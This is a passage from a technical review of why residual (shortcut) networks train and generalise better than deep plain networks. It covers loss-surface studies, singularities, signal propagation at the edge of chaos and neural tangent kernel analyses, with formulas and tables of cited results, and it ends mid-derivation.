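Around the solution of the 20-layer plain network trained on CIFAR-10, the loss formed a smooth bowl. At 56 layers there were large chaotic regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the solution, and at 110 layers the loss rose very steeply in every direction. With shortcuts, the bowl kept almost the same width and shape from 20 to 110 layers. Shortcuts made little visible difference at 20 layers, which fits the small difference in error at that depth. Making the layers two to eight times wider also removed the chaotic regions.

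Li and colleagues used these pictures to explain why training fails. A randomly initialised network typically starts with a loss below 2.5. In the residual networks, the smooth bowl rises to a loss of 4 or more, so a random start probably lies inside it. In the deep plain networks, the bowl is shallower, and a random start probably lies in the rough region outside it, where gradients carry little information. This explanation is a guess about the start of training, based on pictures of the loss near the end of training.

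The slices also cover only two directions out of hundreds of thousands. Any roughness in a slice is present in the full loss, but the loss can be rough in other directions even where a slice looks smooth. To check, Li and colleagues computed the most negative and most positive curvature of the full loss at each point of their plots. The negative curvature was insignificant in the smooth-looking regions and large in the chaotic ones.

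Flatness correlated well with test error across their networks, but they judged this by eye and gave no correlation coefficient. It is also unclear how much of the test error flatness explains, because the deep plain networks with sharp minima had often fitted their training images less well too, and a poor fit would raise the test error on its own.

Later studies have not made the pictures of loss surfaces much more precise. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) compares 20-layer networks with shortcuts, which averaged 92% accuracy over four runs, to 20-layer networks without them, which averaged 90%. It describes each surface with a merge tree, a diagram with one branch for each separate low region, whose branches join at the height where the regions meet. The tree had a single minimum with shortcuts and many branches without them. *LossLens* (2024) makes the same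 comparison and also finds a flatter surface with shortcuts, but its tree had more branches with shortcuts than without. Both studies used 20 layers, a depth at which Li and colleagues had barely seen an effect, so they provide little evidence about networks with 56 or 110 layers. *Landscaper* (2026), which offers more tools for these measurements, notes that comparisons of loss surfaces have mostly been visual and qualitative.

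Theorists have studied the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest, because gradient descent is slow when it is high. In a valley with curvature 100 across and 1 along its floor, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/100, and at that rate each step covers only 2% of the remaining distance along the floor. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) reports a proof that, for networks trained on squared error, a residual network's loss surface is locally better conditioned than that of a convolutional network without shortcuts. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) derives bounds on a closely related condition number for linear networks of any depth and width, and shows how shortcuts and batch normalisation can improve it. In the linear networks of *ANCRe* (2026), badly placed shortcuts gave no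 benefit, and the layout of the shortcuts could change the speed of convergence exponentially.

### Units that stop mattering

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, blame specific flat places in the loss where some weights have no effect on the output. They call these places singularities and describe three kinds:

- **Elimination:** if all the weights into a unit are zero, the unit is always off, and changing its outgoing weights does nothing.
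- **Overlap:** if two units have identical incoming weights, they always give the same output, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.
- **Linear dependence:** if one unit's output is always a fixed combination of the outputs of others, the network could do without it.

Training slows down at and near points in weight space where, for example, a unit's weights are all zero or two units have identical weights, because the loss changes little or not at all in some directions there. Shortcuts help by giving each unit its own input. A unit whose trainable weights are all zero still receives a signal from the layer below, and two units with identical trainable weights still differ because their shortcuts carry different signals.

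Orhan and Pitkow tested this on fully connected networks with 20 hidden layers of 128 units, using CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with more classes. They mostly tracked training accuracy, so their results are about fitting the training data. Plain networks had the largest share of near-zero curvatures and learned slowest. Residual networks had a smaller share and learned faster, and networks with extra shortcuts between all pairs of layers had the smallest share and learned fastest. Orhan and Pitkow also trained 100 plain networks with 30 hidden layers that differed only in their random initial weights and batches. The ten worst were closer to all three kinds of singularity than the ten best. This is a correlation, but the networks shared the same design, and their gradients vanished to a similar degree at the start of training.

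In one experiment, they replaced the identity in the shortcuts with a random orthogonal matrix, which mixes all the channels without losing any information. Training accuracy was slightly better than with identity shortcuts. When they made the matrix progressively less orthogonal, so that different units received more similar signals, accuracy fell, even in versions that kept the gradients from vanishing. The success of the orthogonal shortcuts counts against He and colleagues' account, in which each branch learns a small correction to the identity, because a random mixture of the channels isn't the identity. Shortcuts seem to help because they give each unit a distinct signal.

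In another experiment, Orhan and Pitkow tried to rule out the starting weights as the whole explanation. They subtracted the identity from a residual network's starting weights to cancel the shortcuts, and performance dropped only slightly. But this does not fully cancel the shortcuts. The biases start at zero, so each layer initially computes max(0, Wx) + x. Replacing W with W − I turns this into the larger of x and Wx for each unit. The shortcut still carries the signal wherever Wx is smaller than x, so the network was not plain at the start of training.

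Orhan and Pitkow found some support for their account without using shortcuts. They pushed each unit's bias (the constant it adds to its input) towards its own random target, which makes units differ. This improved the training of plain networks whose early gradients still vanished, but the networks still did much worse than residual ones. Adding one batch normalisation layer in the middle closed much of that gap, which suggests that vanishing gradients were part of the problem in these networks. Orhan and Pitkow say that singularities are only one factor. *Beyond Skip Connection* (2024) builds on their account and reports that a new kind of shortcut, which shrinks and re-expands the signal, moderately reduces elimination in a network's early layers.

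### Noise stability

Yu and Tomasi trained simplified plain and residual networks of 32 and 44 layers ten times each and compared their average training loss after 200 passes through the data. The deeper networks of both kinds had a higher loss, but the increase was larger in the plain networks, from 0.13 to 0.46 (about 3.5 times), than in the residual ones, from 0.055 to 0.083 (about 1.5 times). The 44-layer plain networks used a lower learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

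They think the large copying weights speed up training by giving each channel its own route for the gradient. In a 20-layer residual network, more of the gradient reaching a channel came through the same channel in the last layer than in a plain network, and the difference was greatest early in training, when the loss was falling fastest. When they kept only these same-channel routes and removed nearly all the other connections, a 20-layer network still got 68% of the test images right, compared with 89% for the full network. Increasing the depth of the reduced network from 20 to 44 layers hardly changed its training loss.

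Their explanation for the better test error is different. A network is noise-stable if small random changes to its weights barely change its output. Earlier theoretical work had shown that one can compress a noise-stable network into a simpler one that does nearly the same thing, and simpler networks come with better guarantees on new data. Yu and Tomasi measured stability with a quantity called the layer cushion. For a layer with weights A and input x, it is

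‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖x‖)

A layer's cushion is large when the layer responds strongly to real inputs, so that noise in proportion to its weights is small by comparison. Residual networks had larger cushions than plain ones in all but two layers. In ordinary 20-layer networks with batch normalisation, a similar measure across a whole block averaged 0.20 for one residual block and 0.00000027 for the matching plain block.

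Part of the difference between single layers comes from how the researchers calculated the ratio. For the residual networks, they removed the 1s of the identity from A when computing ‖A‖ but kept them when computing ‖Ax‖, which makes the ratio larger. This was a reasonable choice because they wanted to measure noise in the trained part of the weights, but it favours the residual networks. Their link between noise stability and test error is a conjecture that fits the data. They did not test it by varying stability on its own and measuring the test error.

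### Plain networks that fit their training images

The optimisation view explains only why deep plain networks have high training error. In its simple form, it implies that a plain network that fits its training images should do as well on new images as a residual network.

Li and colleagues' 56-layer networks come close to testing this. The plain network trained at the lower learning rate had a training error only 0.65 points above the residual network's, but a test error 4.94 points above. Worse fit therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the difference in test error. The comparison isn't clean, because the residual network's learning rate was ten times higher, and higher rates often help on new data. But difficulty in fitting the training images seems unlikely to account for the rest of the difference.

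A supporter of the view could reply that optimisation also determines which solution a network reaches. Plain and residual networks that both fit the data may have reached different solutions, and flatness or noise stability might explain why one generalises better. The plain twins support this reply, since they started where a residual network would and matched its test error. But the original claim was that deep plain networks are hard to train, and a network could be very easy to train and still reach a solution that generalises badly. Orhan and Pitkow even suggest that singularities, which slow training, may help a network generalise once its training accuracy levels off.

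Recent theory includes a case where the original view is exactly right. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) studies a two-layer network with one input and adds a trainable straight-line shortcut from input to output. The shortcut doesn't change which functions are optimal, but it ensures that every point where training could stop with all the training examples classified correctly is optimal. The shortcut therefore only helps optimisation in this small network, and nobody has shown that the same holds for deep networks.

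Better initialisation and learning-rate schedules have not closed the gap between plain and residual networks, and Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, doubt that difficulty of training is the whole reason. To remove that difficulty from the comparison, they trained networks first and only then made parts of them linear, so that no network had to be trained with a hard-to-train design. Networks that combined paths of different depths, as residual networks do, still consistently beat those with a single fixed depth.

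They also prove that a residual network isn't just a plain network written differently. A standard branch has two layers with a ReLU between them, and a plain block of the same width generally cannot reproduce the sum of that branch and its input. Yu and Tomasi's equivalent plain networks don't contradict this, because their residual networks had a shortcut around every layer.

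## The view that depth erases the differences between inputs

A plain block passes on only what its own layers compute. If one layer makes two images look nearly alike, later layers receive only a small difference between them, and each may shrink it further. Some theorists think this is why deep plain networks do badly. Their argument starts from untrained networks with random weights. They argue that a network that barely distinguishes its inputs may be unable to fit its training images, and that one that distorts the similarities between images may fit them but still get new ones wrong.

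### Two images in a random ReLU network

Take a very wide plain ReLU network with random weights and no biases, and give it two images. Each layer turns each image into a list of numbers. The correlation ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the starting weights have a variance of 2/width, which keeps the lists at a steady length, the next layer changes the correlation to

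ρ′ = (√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ) / π

Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, credit the mathematics behind this formula to a 2009 paper by Cho and Saul.

Suppose the images start out unrelated, with ρ = 0. A unit in the next layer adds up many randomly weighted numbers, so its totals for the two images behave like two independent draws from a bell curve. The ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so the two outputs can no longer have opposite signs. If the totals have a standard deviation of 1, each output averages 0.40. Because the outputs are independent, their product averages 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. The square of an output averages 0.5, so the layer raises the correlation from 0 to 0.16/0.5 = 0.32 (exactly 1/π).

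The formula gives 0.494 after the second layer, 0.605 after the third and 0.87 after the tenth. After 100 layers the correlation is 0.996, and the angle between the lists has shrunk from 90 degrees to about 5. Two images that start with a correlation of 0.9 end up at 0.997, so the last layer gives nearly the same correlation for similar images as for unrelated ones. This fits what Balduzzi and colleagues saw in deep plain networks without batch normalisation, where each unit was on for every input or off for every input.

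In an infinitely wide network, the angle between two inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth. Jakub and Nica showed that it shrinks faster at finite width, because random fluctuations multiply it by a further factor of about 1 − 1/width in each layer. At a width of 256, this shrinks the angle by only an extra 0.4% per layer, but after 1,000 layers the angle is about 50 times smaller than in an infinitely wide network.

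They also trained 45 network designs ten times each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. Designs with a smaller predicted angle before training tended to have lower test accuracy. But each run made only one pass through the data, and we can't tell from test accuracy alone whether the networks failed to fit or failed to generalise.

### Order, chaos and the line between them

Networks with tanh units, which squash every number into the range from −1 to 1, can go wrong in two opposite ways. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, showed that the outcome depends on the spread of the starting weights (variance σ_w²/width) and of the biases (variance σ_b²). The deciding quantity is

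χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · z)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of the activation function, q is the variance at which the units' totals settle, and E is the average over a normally distributed variable z with variance 1. When two inputs differ slightly, each layer multiplies the difference by random weights and by the slope, so χ is the average factor by which the squared difference grows or shrinks per layer.

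If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1, partly because every input receives the same biases. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even very similar inputs move apart until their correlation settles below 1. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes the infinitely deep chaotic network as a function that is discontinuous everywhere, so even a tiny change to an image can change the output completely.

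The critical line, or edge of chaos, lies between the two phases, at χ = 1. Correlations still approach 1 there, but more slowly than exponentially. ReLU networks with the starting weights described above are on this line, and their correlations reach 0.996 after 100 layers. In the ordered phase with χ = 0.9, 100 layers would shrink a small squared difference by a factor of nearly 40,000.

Poole and colleagues simulated random networks with 1,000 units per layer, and the results closely matched these predictions. The size of the signal settled within about four layers, and the correlations took about 20.

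Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned χ into a depth limit. In the ordered phase, the gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every

ξ = −1 / ln χ

layers. This depth scale is about 9.5 layers when χ is 0.9 and about 100 layers when χ is 0.99. It is infinite on the critical line. The chaotic phase has a similar scale, which measures how quickly correlations approach their lower limit.

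"Deep Information Propagation" tested whether the depth scale ξ limits training, using fully connected tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with many different weight variances. Networks could be trained up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and 600 for χ = 0.99. The paper had no explanation for the number 6. Dropout removes the critical line because it switches off different random units for two identical inputs, so their signals differ. Switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

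These experiments measured training accuracy, so they test how well networks fit the training data. They also don't separate the loss of differences between inputs from vanishing gradients, because χ controls both. Backpropagation multiplies the average squared gradient by χ at each layer, so the gradient vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase.

A correlation near 1 doesn't prove that information has been lost. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that theorists write about whether signals "propagate" without defining the term. Adding the same vector to every image in a dataset can greatly change the correlations between images, but subtracting the vector recovers the original images. So how harmful a correlation of 0.996 is depends on how well training can use the small differences that remain.

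### Failing to train and failing to generalise

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz answered that question for very wide networks by tracking how the neural tangent kernel (NTK) changes from layer to layer. They used two measures, one for each kind of failure.

They measure trainability by the condition number κ of K(X, X), the matrix of similarities among the training images. κ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Each component of the training error shrinks at a rate set by one of the eigenvalues, so at the highest learning rate for which training doesn't diverge, the slowest component needs a number of steps proportional to κ.

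Their measure of generalisation is the mean predictor, K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹, the part of the kernel regression formula that multiplies the training labels. If depth makes this predictor the same for every new image x, and the labels average zero, then the network's expected output is 0 for every new image.

The cat and the dog from the introduction to kernel regression make the difference concrete. Their similarity to each other was 0.5, the new image had similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 to them, and the prediction was 0.6. Now suppose that depth brings every similarity a thousand times closer to 1, so that the three numbers become 0.9995, 0.9997 and 0.9994. The coefficients that fit the labels grow to ±2,000, and the prediction is

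2,000 × (0.9997 − 0.9994) = 0.6

as before. But κ rises from 3 to about 4,000, so gradient descent needs more than a thousand times as many steps to learn which image is the cat. This is the ordered phase. A deep network there can hardly be trained, but it could still generalise if someone trained it for long enough.

In the chaotic phase, an image's similarity to itself grows exponentially with depth, while its similarity to other images stays bounded. Suppose the three similarities between different images fall to 0.0005, 0.0007 and 0.0004 of an image's similarity to itself. Then κ is about 1.001 and the network fits both labels almost at once, but its prediction for the new image is only 0.0003. Random starting weights change a real network's output by far more than that, so the network has memorised the cat and the dog without learning anything it can use on another picture.

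| | Ordered, χ < 1 | Critical, χ = 1 | Chaotic, χ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number κ | Grows exponentially with depth | Levels off at about half the number of training images | Falls to 1 |
| Predictions for new images | Still depend on the image at any depth | Shrink towards 0 like 1/depth | Shrink towards 0 exponentially |

On the critical line, networks of any depth can be trained, but they slowly lose their ability to generalise as depth increases. Xiao and colleagues argue that plain networks with thousands of layers have worked at all because this decay is slow, at a rate of 1/depth.

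They tested the theory by training ordinary convolutional networks of finite width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted its training images perfectly but got only about 10% of the test images right, no better than guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell as depth increased. The depths at which training and generalisation broke down followed the theory's predictions. Fully connected networks gave similar results with 16,000 training images. Philipp, Song and Carbonell had reported in 2017 that very deep tanh networks could be trained but didn't generalise.

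These are unusually clear examples of the two failures, but the setting was chosen to produce them. The training sets were small, and such networks are far less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the ones He and colleagues built.

Deep plain convolutional networks also lose differences between inputs. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) showed that on the critical line, differences that vary from place to place in the image die out with depth and only differences spread evenly over the whole image survive, so the network ends up behaving like a fully connected one. It also found that as convolutional networks got deeper, their test accuracy fell towards that of fully connected networks. Xiao and colleagues explain this by showing that the two kinds of network have almost the same NTK at large depth.

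That result is for networks that feed every position of the last convolutional layer separately into the final layer. Many image classifiers use pooling, which first averages each channel over all positions. With d positions, pooling makes κ about d times larger in the ordered phase and on the critical line, so training is slower. In the chaotic phase it makes the predictions for new images about d times larger, but these predictions still shrink exponentially with depth, so pooling lets networks be only modestly deeper before they stop generalising. Xiao and colleagues computed the test accuracy of infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10, and the results matched this analysis. In one band of settings in the ordered phase, networks without pooling did much better, which is a little surprising because pooling usually helps.

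### What a shortcut preserves

Before residual networks existed, researchers knew of this problem and of one remedy, connecting the input directly to later layers. In his 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Radford Neal asked what kind of function a random network computes as its number of layers grows. A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Huang and colleagues quoted his answer that, with step-function units and no direct connections from the input to later layers, the functions either fail to converge or become "completely unlearnable". The reviewer complained that researchers already knew the paper's main conclusion informally, though Huang and colleagues had put it on firmer ground.

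Duvenaud and colleagues found the same problem in deep Gaussian processes in 2014. A Gaussian process is a random function whose smoothness depends on a kernel, and a deep one feeds the output of each random function into the next. According to *State-space deep Gaussian processes with applications* (2021), Duvenaud and colleagues showed that these functions tend to become flat, with sudden jumps, as layers are added. *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (2020) recounts their reasoning that the whole function's sensitivity to its input is a product of matrices, one per layer, and that as the product gets longer, the output responds to fewer directions of change in the input.

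Their remedy was to connect the original input to every layer. *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) argues informally that this should help because the proof that the functions collapse to constants no longer applies. It also notes that the collapse is unlikely when the layers are wide. *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) has since proved that the connections to the input prevent the collapse.

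A residual shortcut does something slightly different, since it carries forward the running sum of everything so far and not the original input. Its effect on the correlation is easy to calculate from the equations that Xiao and colleagues give for a ReLU residual network. If each branch has a single layer, and f(ρ) is the correlation that a plain layer would produce, then a residual block gives

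ρ′ = (ρ + α² f(ρ)) / (1 + α²)

This is a weighted average of the old correlation and the plain network's new one. Starting from two unrelated inputs, it produces these correlations:

| Layers or blocks | Plain | Residual, α = 1 | Residual, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.708 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.25 |

With α = 1, a residual network of 100 blocks erases about as much of the difference between inputs as a plain network of 50 layers. This modest benefit can't be the whole reason residual networks do so much better. But with α = 0.1, 100 blocks change the correlation less than one plain layer does.

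Shortcuts slow the rate at which tanh networks lose the differences between inputs. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, proved that correlations between inputs in a tanh residual network approach their limit as a power of depth. In a plain tanh network off the critical line, they approach it exponentially. In the residual network, the remaining distance to the limit shrinks like depth^(−0.36) in the slowest case and close to depth^(−0.5) in the fastest, so making a deep network 100 times deeper shrinks that distance only five- to tenfold. Residual networks get this slower decay without a careful choice of starting weights.

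Yang and Schoenholz then trained networks on MNIST to see what predicted test accuracy. For tanh residual networks, it was how much the gradients exploded. For ReLU residual networks, it was the distance between two inputs at the last layer, and the best results came from the settings with the largest distance that didn't cause numerical overflow. The correlation between inputs, which reflects the angle between them, didn't predict performance in any of their experiments. These results support the idea that a network should keep inputs apart, but they count against using the angle to measure how well it does so.

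Shortcuts alone also don't solve this problem in an infinitely deep network. Xiao and colleagues calculated that if the branches keep adding to the signal at a fixed rate, the condition number of a ReLU residual network's NTK levels off at the same value as the plain network's, while the kernel's entries grow exponentially. So the result depends heavily on α. If α shrinks fast enough as the number of blocks grows, the inputs stay apart at any depth. Huang and colleagues rely on this in their argument about infinitely deep residual networks.

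### Finite width and batch normalisation

The theory assumes that a network is much wider than it is deep. *Dropout Universality* (2026) states that the network must have enough units for their totals to follow a bell curve, but not so many layers that small departures from the curve build up and dominate.

Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, worked out what happens when the condition fails. Random fluctuations multiply the squared distance between two inputs by a slightly different factor in each layer. If the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, the average squared distance over many networks stays the same, but in a typical network it shrinks by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A network on the theoretical critical line is therefore in the ordered phase. In a tanh network of width 64, the squared distance typically shrinks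 about 14-fold over 100 layers. Slightly larger starting weights correct this, and for most settings the increase needed falls like 1/width. In Caesar's training runs on MNIST, the correction made little difference to final accuracy, and being near the critical line at a suitable signal size mattered much more.

Real networks also depart from the theory during training. Xiao and colleagues say their results do not directly apply when a network is too narrow, or its learning rate too large, for the NTK to stay fixed.

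Batch normalisation is a bigger obstacle to explaining the 2015 results with the theory above, which leaves it out. He and colleagues used it after every convolution in their plain networks. Xiao and colleagues cite two studies in which batch normalisation helped to remove the ordered phase. If it did so in the 2015 networks, their high training error is unlikely to have come from inputs merging with depth.

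The chaotic phase might still be part of the explanation. In this phase, the largest workable learning rate falls exponentially with depth, so a rate that suits a 20-layer network could be far too high for a 56-layer one. A mildly chaotic network would train well at a low learning rate but generalise worse, as the 56-layer plain network of Li and colleagues did. However, their experiment doesn't show which phase that network was in.

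## The kernel argument that residual networks still generalise at great depth

Xiao and colleagues found that a very wide plain network on the critical line can fit its training images at any depth, but its predictions for new images shrink towards zero like 1/depth. Huang and colleagues analysed a plain ReLU network in the limit of infinite depth and compared it with a residual network whose branch scale α shrinks as blocks are added. They concluded that the plain network can memorise any training set but learns nothing from it that applies to a new image, and that the residual network doesn't have this problem.

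The networks in the kernel argument are fully connected and have no biases, and every input has length 1. The width goes to infinity first and the depth afterwards. The last layer keeps its random starting weights throughout training, which later proved important.

### Why any two different images get a similarity of 1/4

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) adds up one contribution from the weights of each layer. In a plain ReLU network with L layers, layer l contributes

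ρ_(l−1) × (1 − θ_(l−1)/π) × (1 − θ_l/π) × … × (1 − θ_(L−1)/π)

Here ρ_i is the correlation between the signals of the two images after layer i, and θ_i is the angle between them. Each factor in brackets is the chance that a unit that is on for one image is also on for the other.

If the two images are identical, every factor is 1 and the L contributions add up to L. Huang and colleagues divide the kernel by L, so that an image's similarity to itself is 1 at any depth. This rescaling does not change the predictions of kernel regression without a penalty.

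For two different images, the correlation approaches 1 with depth. After i layers the angle is about 3π/i, so the factor for that layer is about 1 − 3/i. Multiplying these factors from layer l to layer L gives about (l/L)³. The last layer contributes about 1, a layer halfway through contributes about 1/8, and the early layers contribute almost nothing. As the number of layers grows, the average of (l/L)³ approaches the area under t³ between 0 and 1, which is 1/4.

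In the limit of infinite depth, the kernel of a plain network gives a similarity of 1 for identical images and 1/4 for any two different ones, so it rates two photographs of the same cat as no more alike than a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. The distance from 1/4 shrinks roughly like log L/L, where L is the depth, so very deep finite networks come close to this kernel.

### Kernel regression on four images

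Take four training images with labels +1, +1, −1 and −1, and use the limiting kernel. Huang and colleagues add a small penalty λ on large coefficients, which adds λ to each image's similarity to itself when the method solves for the coefficients. By symmetry, the coefficients are c, c, −c and −c. The equation for the first image is

(1 + λ)c + c/4 − c/4 − c/4 = 1

which gives c = 4/(4λ + 3). The prediction for that image is then

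c + c/4 − c/4 − c/4 = 3c/4 = 3/(4λ + 3)

With λ = 0 this is exactly 1, so the fit is perfect. With λ = 0.025 it is 0.97. The predictions for the other three images are the same fraction of their labels.

A new image has a similarity of 1/4 to all four training images, so its prediction is (c + c − c − c)/4 = 0. The prediction is also 0 with any other number of training images, provided the labels add up to zero.

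If the labels don't add up to zero, the prediction is nonzero but still useless, because the method assigns every new image to the larger class. For example, with three labels of +1, one of −1 and λ = 0, every new image gets 2/7, or about 0.29.

A network whose output is near zero can still be a good classifier, because only the sign has to be right. In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) found that the sign in infinitely wide and deep plain networks depends on the activation function. ReLU networks take a majority vote of the training labels, as in the example with three labels of +1, because the average output of a ReLU on bell-curve inputs isn't zero. With an activation function whose average output is zero but whose average slope isn't, the network weights the training examples by how close they are to the new one.

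For some of these activation functions, the error rate approaches the lowest achievable rate as the training set grows. With two-dimensional data, for example, the cubic (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 has this property. Radhakrishnan and colleagues assume data spread over part of a sphere, and an infinitely deep network with a cubic activation is very different from the networks engineers use. Still, these networks have no shortcuts, so the collapse that Huang and colleagues describe comes from combining plain layers with ReLU units, not from plain layers alone.

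### The kernel of a very deep residual network

Huang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for residual networks with α = 1/L. The kernel approaches

½ [f(ρ) + ρ(1 − θ/π)]

where ρ and θ now describe the original images and f is the formula from the previous section for the correlation after one plain layer. This is the kernel of a network with a single layer of ReLU units. The two limits treat pairs of images very differently:

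| Correlation between the two images | Infinitely deep plain network | Infinitely deep residual network, α = 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

Such a deep network ends up with a one-layer kernel because its branches are weak. Each block increases the signal's variance by a fraction α² = 1/L², so all L blocks together increase it by only about 1/L. Even the last block therefore receives almost the original image. This means every block contributes nearly the same one-layer kernel, and the average over the L blocks is close to that kernel too.

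The theorem therefore explains why extra depth might do no harm, but not why it helps. Huang and colleagues point out that residual networks in practice often do better on new data as they get deeper, whereas in their limit an infinitely deep network is no better than one with a single block.

Real networks have finite width, so Huang and colleagues also calculated a width sufficient for a network's kernel at the start of training to match the formula. For plain networks they cite a bound that grows roughly like L⁶, so going from 10 to 100 layers multiplies the bound by about a million. For residual networks with α = 1/L, the bound grows only like log L. Much narrower networks may also match the formula. When Huang and colleagues sampled random residual networks with 500 units per layer and up to 300 layers, the average kernel matched the formula very well.

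### Experiments with kernels of up to 2,000 layers

Huang and colleagues tested the kernels on two classification tasks, the digits 0 versus 8 from MNIST and airplanes versus ships from CIFAR-10. They used 200 or 2,000 training images, half from each class, and 2,000 test images, and repeated each run 20 times with different random images. The depth ranged from 1 to 2,000 layers. For this comparison, they computed each kernel from its formula and solved the regression directly, without training any neural networks.

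Training error was zero in every run. The residual kernels' accuracy on test images barely changed with depth, both for α = 1/L and for α = 1/√L, a larger scale that the theorem doesn't cover. The plain kernel's accuracy fell a great deal as depth increased. With 200 training images, it was close to 50%, the chance level for two classes of equal size, from 1,000 layers on for both the digits and the photographs.

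On the photographs, the residual kernel with α = 1/L did best at two layers, then got slightly worse and levelled off at about nine. With α = 1/√L, it did best at about 15 layers and stayed level after that. Neither version improved much with depth after the first few layers.

Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, ran larger tests with all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These are the percentages of test images that each kernel classified correctly:

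| Kernel | CIFAR-10, 5 layers | CIFAR-10, 100 layers | SVHN, 5 layers | SVHN, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.3% | 48.3% | 74.4% | 21.1% |
| Residual, α = 1/L | 58.2% | 57.5% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Residual, α = 1/√L | 58.3% | 58.3% | 78.4% | 78.1% |

At 100 layers, the residual kernels do far better than the plain one. At five layers, the three kernels are almost equal on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN only the one with α = 1/√L is clearly better. Shortcuts therefore help little when each kernel has its best depth. Real residual networks, however, do much better than real plain ones even when each has its best depth, and He and colleagues' 110-layer residual network classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Belfer and colleagues conclude that the NTK gives "only a partial explanation" of the success of residual networks. They suggest that the rest may come from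 easier optimisation, finite width or convolution.

### The same functions, with a sharper or a flatter kernel

A kernel determines which functions regression can learn and assigns each one a norm. Among the functions that fit the data, regression without a penalty chooses the one with the smallest norm. Belfer and colleagues proved that the plain and residual kernels of any finite depth contain exactly the same functions, which are also those of the Laplace kernel, a standard kernel in which similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Huang and colleagues' finding that plain networks cannot learn therefore concerns the limit of infinite depth. A plain kernel of 100 layers can represent every function a residual kernel can, but it assigns those functions different norms.

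The prices depend on how sharply the similarity drops as two images move apart. For two images separated by a very small angle, Belfer and colleagues' formula means that a residual kernel falls from 1 by about

(angle in degrees / 360) × (1 + α²L)/(1 + α²)

For a plain kernel the second factor is simply L. A large factor makes the kernel spiky, so that a training image affects predictions only for images that are almost identical to it. At L = 100 the factor is as follows:

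| Kernel with 100 layers | Spike coefficient | Drop in similarity for images 0.1° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 0.028 |
| Residual, α = 1 | 50.5 | 0.014 |
| Residual, α = 1/√L = 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.0005 |
| Residual, α = 1/L = 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.0003 |

With α = 1, which Kaiming He and colleagues used in 2015, the numerator grows in proportion to depth, and the kernel becomes spiky about half as fast as the plain network's kernel. In this theory, a shortcut therefore doesn't protect a network unless the branches are also made weaker as the network gets deeper.

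Belfer and colleagues' results for 90 small datasets from a public repository agree with this. The average accuracy of the plain kernel fell from 85.5% at five layers to 80.9% at 100, and that of the residual kernel with α = 1 fell from 86.0% to 79.9%. With α = 1/L, the residual kernel's average accuracy fell from 85.6% to 85.4%. The averages for α = 1 cover only 63 of the datasets, because the calculation was numerically unstable on the others.

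Two other papers, which share three authors, reached similar conclusions about α. In *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved that the kernel of an unscaled residual network also approaches an uninformative limit, at a rate that is a power of the depth whatever the spread of the starting weights. *Stable ResNet* (2020) shows that if the branches are instead scaled by suitably decreasing factors and the network has biases, the kernel converges to one that can approximate any continuous function.

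### The untrained last layer

Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, found that the limit Huang and colleagues obtained depends on leaving the last layer untrained. If the last layer is trained too, the kernel of an infinitely deep residual network with α = 1/L becomes the dot product of the two inputs. This is the kernel of a linear classifier, which does not involve the network's ReLU units.

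The sizes of the contributions explain this. In Huang and colleagues' formulas, before any rescaling, the similarity of an image to itself that comes from the branch weights is

2Lα²(1 + α²)^(L−1)

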